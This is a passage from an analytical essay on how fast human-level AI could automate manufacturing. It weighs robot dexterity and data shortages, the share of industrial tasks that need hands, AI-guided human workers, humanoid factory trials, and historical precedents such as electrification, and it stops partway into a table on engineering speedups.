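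Li and colleagues then replaced the general model with a stronger one, GPT-6 Sol, and left everything else unchanged. Success on the original tasks rose from 67% to 83%. This is a very direct test of a better mind in the same body, although the simulated body never wears out and the stronger model took longer on every group of tasks. The researchers sorted only the AI's own decision errors, so their tally can't show how often the arm caused a failure. Most of the decision errors that remained came from aiming at the wrong object or place, or from declaring the job finished too soon.

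On a real arm, the system put a cube, a piece of corn or a battery into a bowl or a box in 95% of 120 attempts. A person interfered in half of the attempts by moving or replacing things. These tasks are well within a gripper's physical abilities.

Physical Intelligence had found that a general model without its robot training failed every one of Holson's tasks, even after practising on the same examples. This is consistent with the MotorMind result because the general model in MotorMind only chooses short, simple moves, while the one in Physical Intelligence's comparison had to learn whole skills, such as working a key into a lock. General intelligence seems to carry over well to deciding what to do next but, so far, poorly to delicate movement.

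Speed is the other problem. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of next move in 60% of test questions and took 8.7 seconds per question. A much smaller model took 0.28 seconds but was right only 36% of the time. If human-level AI is also slow at first, it will need fast low-level controllers. Training them is largely programming work, so human-level AI could do much of it, but the training needs examples of real movement, which are scarce.

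### Touch and the missing data

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that even far more of the usual training would fail to make humanoids dexterous. He has founded several robot companies, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He calls the idea that humanoids will take over people's manual jobs within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

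Brooks's case rests on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive pressure receptors, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Scientists have found fifteen families of nerve cells that contribute to touch in the hand, including some that detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip and others that detect stretching of the skin. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long.

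Brooks doubts that a robot could learn this from examples the way AI learned speech and vision, because engineers had already spent decades learning to record and transmit sound and pictures and knew which parts of the signal people need. Nobody has learned to record, store and play back touch. Figure and Tesla have said they will train humanoids on videos of people's hands, but videos don't record forces. Brooks also thinks most projects are teaching the wrong skill. They train a robot to go straight from what it senses to what it does next, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

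Brooks is just as doubtful about the hardware. The two-finger gripper dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. He says nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he kept his old forecast that dexterous robot hands will not be generally available before 2030. He predicts they will be by 2040, but adds "I hope!"

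Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest set of robot data from teleoperation held about one year's worth and took a little under a year to collect. At that pace, a robot equivalent of ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

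The obvious shortcuts, simulation and online video, have problems too. Simulators work well for robots that walk or fly but are unreliable when a gripper touches things, because friction and tiny deformations are hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.

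### Numb fingers, hooks and fleets

Goldberg and Brooks describe real shortages, but the woman with numb fingertips did light the match, and a factory can often tolerate a slow worker, particularly one that can work around the clock. Binder points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. He says that robot hands are already better than these, and that a human-level AI would be patient as well as intelligent.

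A reader put a similar case to Brooks, citing Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory jobs require, and that she couldn't, for example, pick an object out of a bag by feel. He added that plenty of people without arms live full lives but can't do factory jobs unless someone restructures the work.

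Binder envisions restructuring the work. A machine doesn't need fingers to hold a welding torch if someone bolts the torch to its arm. Brooks disputes a stronger claim, that a humanoid can do everything a person does in an unchanged workplace. Over the next fifteen years, he expects many robots that roll on wheels, have one to three arms and often use two-finger grippers or suction cups, though people will still call them humanoids. Binder's factory could run on such machines. Brooks's argument does add to the lag the time needed to rebuild workstations, which will vary a lot between new and old plants.

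Robots' results on Holson's tasks are also partly evidence against Brooks. He had used Holson's list to show how much robots couldn't do, including cleaning peanut butter off their own hands. By December 2025, Physical Intelligence's robot had cleaned peanut butter off its hand using cameras and no sense of touch. Brooks could fairly answer that a robot trained for one task at a time, with a success rate near 50%, isn't generally dexterous. The results from π0.7 make that answer weaker than it was a year ago.

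Goldberg's data gap is a shortage of robots. He measures it in years of robot time, so 100,000 robots working round the clock would record 100,000 years of data in one year. At 2026 production rates, a fleet of that size could exist soon. The data would have to be varied, though, and Goldberg says firms save little of what their industrial robots record, partly because the robots repeat the same tasks. Firms also won't buy 100,000 robots until the robots are useful, and the robots need the data to become useful.

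Goldberg's solution is to start with narrow jobs and combine learning with conventional engineering. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. Alternatively, if human-level AI could run existing robots even slowly and clumsily, they could start earning money and recording data at once. Binder adds that a grasp takes only a second or two, so a fleet could practise grasping an enormous number of times.

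Robots also may not need anything like 100,000 years of data, which is how much today's AI models used to learn language and vision. People learn manual skills from far less, and an AI that could pick up any remote job would presumably have to learn quickly too. Physical Intelligence needed only hours of new data per task, but it started with a model already trained on much more robot data.

### Cables, blind corners and worn joints

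Even Binder expects some jobs to be too hard for today's robots. Handling floppy objects is among the hardest. Machines can cut, strip and crimp wires and tape them into bundles, but no machine can lay out a whole wiring harness, the branching bundle of cables inside a car or an appliance. The cables don't hold a shape, nearly every design is different, and cheap human labour has made automation hard to justify. Better prediction of how objects move should help, and recent video models are improving at that.

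Work that has to be done out of sight is harder still. A technician may have to find a connector behind a flange, or undo a bolt deep inside a cabinet, entirely by feel. Physical Intelligence's method of judging force by sight needs a clear view, so its success with peanut butter is little evidence that robots could do this kind of job. Holson says nobody yet knows how a robot would find keys in a pocket. Touch sensors are worse than cameras, cost more and break more easily. Clara Collier, the interviewer in the debate between Cotra and Lee, mentions the possibility of adding other sensors to make up for poor touch, much as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). Such sensors might help in a dark cabinet if there is room for them.

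Designers can remove many such jobs from new plants. They can run cables where a machine can reach them, and use plugs and locating pins that a robot can line up without relying on touch. Crews can also remove a failed unit and repair it on a bench, as they do in aviation. None of this helps much with existing power stations and chemical works, where owners would have to replace equipment early or keep employing people. Binder expects some of both.

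Strength and speed may matter less than they seem to. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that two humanoids beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the faster in 9.39 seconds. Yet Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids there struggled to hammer nails. Motors powerful enough for that sprint are surely powerful enough to drive a nail, so the trouble is more likely to be grip or control. Holson put hammering a nail on his second, harder list of tasks, along with catching a thrown egg and getting a cover onto a duvet.

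Laboratory trials are a poor guide to how reliably a robot will work over long periods. A robot that does one task a minute, day and night, makes 1,440 attempts a day. At the 95% success rate that MotorMind reached on a real arm, it would fail 72 times a day, and even at 99.9% it would fail once or twice a day. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Ambi's sorting machines still drop a package a few times an hour and need a person's help. One company that uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders keeps a remote team to step in when a robot gets stuck.

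Human-level AI could replace that remote team, because its members already do the job through a screen. It could also notice a joint getting hot or noisy and put less load on it, but a person or machine would still have to replace the joint. Lee points out that motors don't heal the way a cut finger does. This is manageable for ordinary industrial arms, since makers already sell sealed versions that survive in foundries. Jointed fingers and walking legs have no such record of durability, and a few minutes of video isn't enough to establish one.

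### What would count against each side

Binder's claim would be in doubt if AI came to do nearly all office and engineering work while existing robots still couldn't do routine repairs, even with practised people controlling them. GPT-6 Sol raised success rates in the same body in MotorMind, so an earlier warning would be if stronger models stopped doing this. Lee's worry about wear would be more convincing if robots passed every laboratory test but customers kept returning them with broken wrists.

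Brooks would be wrong about training if a robot with cameras and simple grippers could do hundreds of unfamiliar jobs, in places nobody had tidied for it, about as reliably as a person. He would be wrong about hardware if tough, dexterous hands were on general sale before 2030. A capable general-purpose robot trained on a few hundred years of data would show that Goldberg's data gap was smaller than it looked. If robots were still brittle after firms had collected tens of thousands of years of varied data, that would be evidence against counting on bigger fleets to solve the problem.

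Cotra wonders whether $100 million would be enough to build a great robot hand, or whether nobody knows how. Someone could test this before AI improves. If the money were enough, the main reason today's hands are poor would be a lack of customers, and human-level AI would bring customers. If it weren't, Brooks's 2040 date would look much more reasonable.

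## Task inventories: how much industrial work needs a body or hands

The more work needs hands, the more it matters that robot hands are poor. In July 2026, in the fifth essay of his series on growth, Binder tried to measure how much work needs hands in the industries that would have to run without people. He found that about a third of their work takes movement and dexterity, and guessed that only a few per cent would be beyond today's machines.

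His estimate covers only part of the lag, the extra time engineers would need after human-level AI to work out which machines to build.

### Sorting the jobs

Binder models the economy that could copy itself fastest, with robots and chips replacing every worker and production methods unchanged. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, construction grows from under 5% of output to almost 20%, while consumer goods and most services nearly vanish. Many of the jobs people argue about, such as doctor, lawyer and babysitter, therefore don't matter for this question. Researchers mostly don't matter either, because Binder assumes the designs already exist. The remaining jobs are mostly heavy-industry trades.

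He then splits each occupation into activities using O*NET, the US government's database of what workers do. One activity, operating industrial equipment, covers 14 tasks in 11 occupations, according to *Operate industrial equipment*, a Singulariki web page based on the same data. Binder weights each activity by the number of people who do it and sorts the activities by what it would take to automate them. The last three rows of the table divide the 33% of work that requires movement and dexterity.

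| Kind of work | Share of all the work | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | about 53% | AI alone |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and other machines | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with AI at the controls |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a cheap drone that carries them |
| Manual work in factories | about 16.5% | Robot arms and wheeled robots |
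| Manual work in the field | about 10.5% | Rugged mobile machines, many not yet designed |
| Manual maintenance and repair | about 6% | Roughly humanoid robots |

The remote work is mostly routine paperwork, record-keeping and coordination. Operating machines is harder, but Binder points out that even the hardest machines take people at most several thousand hours to master, and driverless lorries already haul ore in some mines.

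A bookbinder's job shows how the sorting works. The job resembles a lot of other factory work, though an economy devoted to making machines would need few bookbinders. According to O*NET's *Print Binding and Finishing Workers*, three of its most important tasks are checking samples for defects such as torn pages, reading work orders to see how to set up the machine, and fitting or adjusting parts such as knives and rollers. In Binder's scheme, a camera could do the first task. The second would be remote work, or unnecessary if software sent the order straight to the machine. Only fitting or adjusting parts needs hands, so one of the three tasks on this short list is manual.

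But a bookbinder might read a work order in one minute and spend an hour changing the knives. Binder counts people and tasks rather than hours, so his 33% could be well below the share of working time that people spend on manual tasks. Whether a robot could do the third task also depends on the machine's age. A robot arm could easily swap knives that slide onto locating pins, but might struggle with an old machine whose screws only fingers can reach.

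Counting whole jobs gives a very different result. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Gross and fine manipulation*, 97% of American workers in 2018 had jobs that required fine use of the hands. That included every accountant but only 88% of construction labourers, presumably because accountants type. AI can fill in a spreadsheet without hands, so Binder's count of tasks is the better guide here, despite its crude weights.

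The shares come from one person's sorting of American occupations. Factories in poorer countries use more manual labour, so the manual share there is probably higher. Nobody has tested the categories by trying to automate a sample of these jobs. Binder describes some plausible machines for construction, such as a lift with robot arms in place of the workers' basket, but he admits he hasn't graded the tasks one by one.

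A separate study does support his view of which jobs are hardest to automate. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 O*NET tasks on criteria such as how much unwritten know-how they take and how much training data exists. Maintenance, farming and construction were the least exposed to automation, and management and science the most. The scores are based on what makes tasks hard for AI in general, so they are little help in estimating how many tasks would still be hard for human-level AI.

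### From a few hard tasks to a short delay

Binder guessed the "few percent" rather than calculating it from the table. This work is mainly handling floppy cables, working by feel where nobody can see, and the most dexterous manipulation. He expects a larger share of the work to be awkward for machines in plants built for people.

He concludes that not knowing what to build would add little to the lag, because designs could improve during the build-out. Firms could make a range of robots with plausible strength and dexterity, put them to work, and see where they failed. The AIs operating them could report exactly what went wrong and design better robots.

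That argument works for a slow or clumsy robot, which still gets some of the work done, but it is weaker for a task that no robot can do at all. If a power station needs 1,000 connections and robots can make 970 of them, it produces no electricity until somebody makes the other 30.

Small gaps in what robots can do also add up across a plant. Suppose each kind of job has an independent 3% chance of being one that robots can't do. A plant that depends on thirty kinds of job would then have a 40% chance of running without people, and one that depends on a hundred would have about a 5% chance. Real gaps are unlikely to be independent. If the same cabling problem is all that keeps people in almost every plant, solving it would let almost all of them run without people.

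The economists Jones and Tonetti found evidence of such weak links in American history. They calculated that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, the private business sector's productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023. Human-level AI would take over many new tasks at once, so this result doesn't imply slow growth at first. But it does suggest that once machines have taken over most tasks, improving them further won't help much until they can do the rest.

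Binder replies that people can do the tasks that haven't been automated. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. He thinks engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then too.

The arithmetic is right if the freed workers can do the jobs that robots can't. If robots take over 97 jobs in an economy of 100 workers, output can't rise until some of the freed workers join the remaining three. Doubling output every year takes three recruits in the first year, six in the second and 48 in the fifth, by which time almost everybody is doing these jobs. If robots couldn't do six of the 100 jobs, the economy would run out of recruits after about four years instead of five. So if Binder underestimated how much work robots can't do by a factor of two, growth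 would hit the limit only a year sooner.

Being wrong about how many recruits could learn the work would matter more. If only nine of the 97 could, output would stop growing after two years, at four times its original level.

Scattered work also takes more people than its share of tasks suggests. At a remote mine like the one in Lee's example, robots might need help for only ten minutes a day, but if nobody can predict when, someone has to be on call. Covering one post around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks. A travelling repair crew could serve several mines, but each mine would then have to wait for the crew to arrive.

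All this concerns how fast output could grow, but full automation also requires machines to do the last few per cent of the work, as does Cotra's test of whether industry could outlast humanity. Binder expects better sensors and plants designed for robots to shrink that remainder, but he doesn't say when it would disappear. On his account, fast growth could begin years before full automation.

### People as hands for AI

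In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman described how people might do manual work until there are enough robots. Workers new to a job would wear a headset and a smartphone, and an AI would watch through the camera and explain each movement. People who had lost office jobs could then build the first waves of robots. If hand movements make up about 10% of work today, as Shulman supposed, a rich country could increase its supply of manual labour about tenfold.

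That 10% is probably too low for the trades that matter most here. O*NET asks workers how much of their time they spend using their hands to handle, control or feel objects. Singulariki's *Spend time using your hands to handle, control, or feel objects* gives an average of 4.94 out of 5 for electricians and 3.31 for all occupations. These ratings may include time spent holding a tool while deciding what to do with it, so they don't refute Shulman, but electricians plainly do more than a tenth of their job by hand.

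Shulman made a broader case a year later in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He was answering an objection economists often raise, that whatever AI can't improve will come to dominate the economy and slow its growth. He replied that people still became far richer after farming became efficient and shrank to a small part of the economy. Even if nobody could ever build a dexterous robot, he expects the economy to expand enormously before every worker is busy doing manual work. He also argued that a shortage of skills, rather than of people, limits how quickly firms such as the chipmaker TSMC and its supplier ASML can grow, and that AI instructors could supply much of that skill.

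Davidson and Hadshar get their tenfold rise in output by multiplying three gains (2 × 3 × 2 = 12) and rounding down. Their footnotes give ranges for the first two gains. The table shows how the total changes across those ranges. In the low case, no office workers take up manual jobs.

| Source of the gain | Low | Their estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 1.5× | 2× | 2× |
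| Better-run firms | 1.7× | 3× | 3.7× |
| More manual workers | 1× | 2× | 2× |
| **Combined** | **2.6×** | **12×** | **15×** |

The first gain rests on studies that compare a firm's best workers with its average ones. Workers three standard deviations above the average produce 1.6 times as much in one study and 1.9 times in another. But those workers have had practice, and a commenter on Forethought's paper objected that micromanaging novices can't give them muscle memory. Replying to another reader, a co-author agreed that instruction alone might not bring workers up to the level of the best. The gain could exceed twofold in poorer countries, where many workers produce far less than they could with good direction.

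For the second gain, Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI moves the average firm up by two standard deviations. They chose two instead of three because better management doesn't quickly replace old equipment. There may still be some double counting, since the best firms do well partly because they have better workers.

The third gain requires enough people to move into manual work to double the number of manual workers. Another commenter pointed out that manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there aren't enough office workers to double the manual workforce, and that many of them might prefer to live on benefits. The doubling is more plausible in a rich country with many office workers.

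The biggest problem is that extra workers need machines. The same commenter noted that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, and cited an AI model's estimate that light manufacturing runs about 100 of the week's 168 hours. Binder's growth rates for plants that never stop imply that existing equipment could produce only about twice as much as it does now. Any further increase would have to come from faster processes, less waste or new machines. The commenter thought a tenfold rise was possible only if factories switched to more valuable products, such as robots. A two- or threefold rise in the quantity of steel and machinery seems a safer guess for the first few years.

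Filling Binder's gap, though, requires only enough people to do the few jobs that robots can't, rather than a tenfold rise. These may be the hardest jobs to teach. Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when automation removes the most complex parts of an occupation, more people can do the rest, and when it removes the simple parts, fewer can. AI-directed labour would have both effects. An AI could diagnose the fault, which would open repair work to beginners, but robots would take the easy repairs and leave people with harder ones, such as the connector behind the panel. The AI could watch these repairs through the worker's camera but would have no sense of touch.

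Shulman expected this phase to be short because he thought people working under AI direction could build enough robots in less than a year to outproduce human manual labor. Denain and Rivière's estimate of production reaching 5 to 10 million humanoids a year after three years suggests a much longer wait, because the world has billions of workers, although better management could shorten it. People would probably still do much of the manual work for several years after human-level AI.

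## Factories without workers and the pace of real rollouts

If Binder is right, a few jobs that are awkward to automate will outlast all the others. The factories with the fewest workers today are a good place to look for these jobs, because human engineers got those plants running without human-level AI.

### Plants that run almost without people

The usual example of a factory without workers belongs to FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine tools. The trade magazine Industrial Automation India says the plant has run for years "without the lights on".

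FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* describes more modest automation. Robots do every step in making servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive a robot's motors, and the machining shops can run unattended through nights and weekends. But people still work beside robots to assemble spindles for machining centres and the heavy parts of FANUC's moulding and wire-cutting machines. A fast-growing industry would need large numbers of these machine tools.

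Parts of FANUC come close to reproducing themselves. Its moulding machines make plastic parts for its controllers and motors, and its machining shops cut parts for more moulding machines. But FANUC is still far from making everything it needs to build its machines. For instance, it buys chips, and it has long bought precision reducers from another Japanese firm, Nabtesco.

| Plant | What machines do | What people do | What comes from outside |
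|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, Japan | Machine parts, build amplifiers, test robots | Help assemble machine tools, keep the lines running | Metal, chips, reducers |
| Xiaomi's phone factory, Beijing | Assemble, test and pack phones | Maintain and set up the lines | Chips, screens, cameras, batteries |
| Advanced chip plants | Carry and process wafers | Repair machines, adjust processes | Lithography machines, wafers, gases, spare parts |

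Xiaomi opened a phone factory in 2024 to make ten million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. The company's founder, Lei Jun, says the factory can run round the clock with no production workers. This is the company's claim about its own showpiece, and the factory handles only the last stage of making a phone. Most of the difficult manufacturing happens at the suppliers.

In a chip plant, vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, and software decides where each box goes next. Hardly anyone touches a wafer in the months it takes to finish one. But the plants still employ thousands of people. In 2024 TSMC expected three planned plants in Arizona to cost more than $65 billion and create about 6,000 permanent jobs, which is over $10 million of investment per job. In the debate with Cotra, Lee says that chip plants need people largely because machines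 sometimes break, and someone with very specific knowledge has to be there on the night shift to fix them.

Human-level AI could supply the specific knowledge needed to repair a clean-room machine, but a person or robot would still have to open the machine and change the part.

All three kinds of plant make huge numbers of nearly identical things, and engineers designed the buildings and often the products to suit the machines. Most factories are nothing like this. The robot industry's federation puts the world average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66 employees (IFR 2026). Even Singapore, which ranks second in the world, has more than eleven employees per robot.

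### Three automation drives that fell short

In 2017 Tesla tried to automate far more of its Model 3 assembly than other carmakers did, and Elon Musk later wrote that "humans are underrated." The company planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of that year. It got there six months late, after removing a network of conveyors and adding an assembly line staffed by people in a tent.

One machine laid fibreglass mats on top of battery packs, but it often failed to pick up the fluffy material, which stopped the line. The mats were meant to reduce noise. Tesla's engineers eventually tested cars with and without them and found no difference, so they removed both the mats and the robot.

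Human-level AI would probably have prevented much of this, because asking whether a part is necessary and simulating a conveyor system before anyone builds it are both desk work. But Tesla's human engineers could have asked about the mats too. An AI only as good as they were, working for the same boss to the same deadline, might have made some of the same mistakes.

In 2011 Foxconn's chairman, Terry Gou, said the company would go from 10,000 robots to a million within three years, about one for each of its workers. By 2016 it had installed about 40,000. Better planning could not easily have closed the gap, because robot arms could polish and weld metal cases but struggled with tiny screws and flexible cables, and the phones changed every year.

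Annual product changes are still a problem for electronics and battery makers. Cang Yu, a vice-president at the robot maker Galaxy General, says in Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) that refitting an automated line takes so long that the next model often arrives before sales of the last one have covered the cost. Even the same battery pack can need its label in a different position for different customers.

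Human-level AI would remove a good part of that cost, because it could reprogram robots for a new phone remotely. Somebody would still have to make new grippers and fixtures. AI would help less with handling the cables, which Binder expects to be among the hardest jobs for existing robots. Foxconn also had little reason to persist while it could hire people cheaply.

Adidas had the least to gain from smarter software. In the late 2010s it opened two highly automated shoe plants, called Speedfactories, in Germany and the United States. Each could make about half a million pairs a year, while Adidas sold roughly 400 million. In 2019 the company announced that it would close both plants and use some of their methods at its suppliers in China and Vietnam.

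The Speedfactories suited only a narrow range of running shoes and were far from the firms that make soles, fabrics and glue. AI engineers might have widened the range, but they could not have moved the suppliers. A robot that halved the labour in a shoe would also have saved little money compared with employing low-paid workers in Vietnam. Human-level AI could eventually make robots cheap enough to undercut those wages, but manufacturers would first have to mass-produce the robots.

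### Humanoids at work in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented humanoid trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two robots from Figure took part, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). They picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. BMW Group reports that they moved more than 90,000 parts in around 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

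That is about 72 parts an hour, or three per car. It is a real production job, but a small one. A person working 40 hours a week would reach 1,250 hours in about seven months. BMW says the robot worked ten-hour shifts every weekday for ten months. That would be more than 2,100 hours for a single robot, so either the shifts were often shorter or the robots spent a lot of time idle. Figure said afterwards that the forearm was the part most likely to fail, which fits Lee's worry about joints.

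In June 2026 BMW Group (2026) announced a second project at Spartanburg with a newer model, Figure 03. The robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Another machine takes the parts to human assembly workers. BMW's announcement doesn't give the number of robots involved or how often people have to help them. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that the plant's head of logistics told the *New York Times* "they're still slower than humans".

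Other companies' results look similar, and nearly all of them are self-reported.

| Plant | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's car plant | Fitting self-tapping nuts | 98% success |
| Xiaomi's car plant | Sorting console covers, folding bins | 90% success |
| CATL, batteries | Moving and picking materials | Replaced some workers from March 2026 |
| SAIC-GM, batteries | Processing battery cells | About two seconds per cell |
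| Hyundai, Georgia | Training only | Sorting parts from 2028 |

The figures for Xiaomi, CATL and SAIC-GM come from Gasgoo. Xiaomi says its nut-fitting robot's success rate is one percentage point below people's. If people succeed 99% of the time, the robot fails twice as often, and somebody has to deal with each failure on a moving line.

Hyundai's Georgia plant is new and already heavily automated. Hansen (2026), in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*, describes cars going through many steps "without a person in sight", though people still fill crucial roles. Wheeled robots carry the cars through the final stage of assembly. In May the plant was preparing to add a second shift of workers and a second production line. According to IT之家, human trainers are still teaching the plant's Atlas humanoids by teleoperation. Atlas can carry 30 kg continuously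 and runs for about four hours before it has to swap its own battery.

Warehouses have gone much further with robots that look nothing like people. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, which made wheeled robots that carry shelves to workers. By mid-2025 Amazon had a million robots of various kinds and still employed about one and a half million people. One of its newer machines, Vulcan, uses a sense of touch to put goods on shelves and take them off. In 2025 Amazon said Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the items in its warehouses and could call a person when it couldn't handle one. Amazon has also tested Agility's humanoid, Digit, mainly for moving empty boxes.

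Some experts doubt that factory robots need legs. Ben Armstrong, who runs a centre for industrial research at MIT, says in Carscoops that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is trying stationary robots with arms and hands.

It is hard to tell how many humanoids do industrial work, because published figures differ widely. By Counterpoint Research's figures, about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, or 18% of shipments. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70% went to industrial and commercial customers, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. "Commercial" may include shops and tourist sites, but Counterpoint's share for guides and shop assistants is only 19%, so this doesn't explain the whole difference. IDC (2026) found that more than 85%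 of humanoids were used in shows, education, data collection and guided tours.

The lower industrial figures seem more believable, because third-quarter growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places, according to DIGITIMES. Even 4,000 humanoids in half a year is far fewer than the 600,000 or more conventional robots factories installed in 2025.

Orders from factories are rising all the same. UBTech, a Chinese company that sells mostly to car and electronics makers, has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. It delivered only about a thousand humanoids in the first half of the year, so to meet the target it would have to ship around four times as many in the second. Investors have become less confident. Boston Dynamics has shelved plans to go public, according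 to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

Most of these humanoids carry and sort parts for people to assemble. The people still working at FANUC and in the chip plants do other jobs, such as fitting heavy assemblies and repairing machines. So even the successful trials so far give little evidence of how soon robots could do the last jobs in an automated factory.

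### The case for decades

Edison opened New York's first central power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and didn't pass half until around 1920.

The economic historian Paul David explained why factories were slow to benefit from electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved a little fuel. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this required a new building, and owners whose old buildings still worked had good reason to wait. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design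 the new kind of plant.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use electrification as one of their main precedents for AI. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. In their view, adoption cannot go faster than people can change their habits, workplaces and rules, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

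By this argument, human-level AI is only an invention, and most of the delay in automating factories comes after the invention. Lee's median of fifty years would then be unremarkable.

Robots that already work add some support.

| Technology | Starting point | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | First central power station, 1882 | Half of mechanical power, about 1920 |
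| Starship's delivery robots | Company founded, 2014 | About 2,700 robots, late 2025 |
| Amazon's warehouse robots | Purchase of Kiva, 2012 | One million robots, mid-2025 |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Open to the public in Phoenix, 2020 | Over 400,000 rides a week, February 2026 |

Starship's robots, Lee's favourite example, needed no major invention, yet after eleven years the whole fleet is still small enough to fit in a large car park. Sales of professional service robots, a wider market that includes machines for warehouses and hospitals, grew 24% in 2025, according to the IFR. At that rate, sales double about every three years, much slower than the yearly doubling in many forecasts of an industrial explosion.

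### The reply

Unlike steam engines or electric motors, human-level AI could redesign factories and train electricians. It could supply its own engineers and managers, and could talk an inexperienced person through installing a machine. Delays caused by a shortage of those skills would therefore be shorter than in past rollouts. This reply is implicit in most of the short estimates, including Shulman's and Forethought's.

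AI could shorten some of the delays that slowed factory electrification more than others. Engineers took decades of trial and error to learn how to lay out an electric factory, whereas copies of one AI could share what each of them learned the same day. But engineering skill doesn't make a sound old building worthless. How long owners wait to replace one depends on how much better the new plant would be. Early electric motors saved a little fuel, while a factory that needs no workers would save its whole wage bill and could run all night.

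Growth also makes old factories matter less. David noted that the fastest-growing industries electrified first because they were putting up new buildings anyway. If an industry doubled its capacity every year and built only automated plants, about 97% of its capacity would be automated after five years, even if none of its original factories were converted. But those old factories may make parts that all the new ones need.

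Waymo's history similarly divides into developing the technology and rolling it out. Waymo spent the eleven years from the project's start in 2009 to public driverless rides in Phoenix largely on making the software good enough. If remote driving counts as remote work, those years fall before the lag between human-level AI and full automation begins. The years since 2020 are a fairer comparison, because Waymo has spent them proving that its cars are safe, buying and equipping vehicles, and getting permission to operate in one city after another.

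Growth seems to have been fast in some of those years. Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, doubling about every seven months. Most taxi rides still have a human driver, and Lee expects that to take years more to change. But a rollout can look stalled for a long time and then grow quickly, so Starship's eleven slow years don't prove that forty more will follow.

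A large fleet of robots could speed up some reliability testing. As a rule of thumb, a robot has to do about three million operations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million. A thousand robots each doing one operation a minute would reach that total in a little over two days. Testing whether a robot's elbow lasts five years takes much longer, although engineers can speed up wear by running the joint harder than normal.

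Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that consent is the limiting factor. A company has to trust an AI manager before handing it a chemical works, and the company's insurers and customers have to agree. The two expect much of people's future work to consist of directing and supervising AI, partly because people will want to stay in control. If they are right, some factories may keep human staff long after machines could replace them.

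Electrification is therefore a better guide to how long people might take to hand over their factories to AI than to how long capable AI would need to rebuild them. Forty years seems too long for industries that are expanding quickly and stand to save most of their labour costs, but a small, profitable plant that makes one obscure part may take that long if its owner sees no reason to change.

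## How much faster would superhuman engineers build?

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee allows ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to a hundred million robots or more. That would fall to five to ten years if AI engineers worked twice as fast as people, and to one or two years if they worked ten times as fast. The lag therefore depends heavily on the engineering speedup, which is how many times faster design, building or conversion would go with AI than in projects run by people.

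Nobody has measured this speedup for factories, so forecasters guess. Epoch AI could think of only one public analysis, Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system, that estimates what a specific technology would require with AI doing the work.

| Source | Assumed speedup | What gets faster |
|---|---|---|
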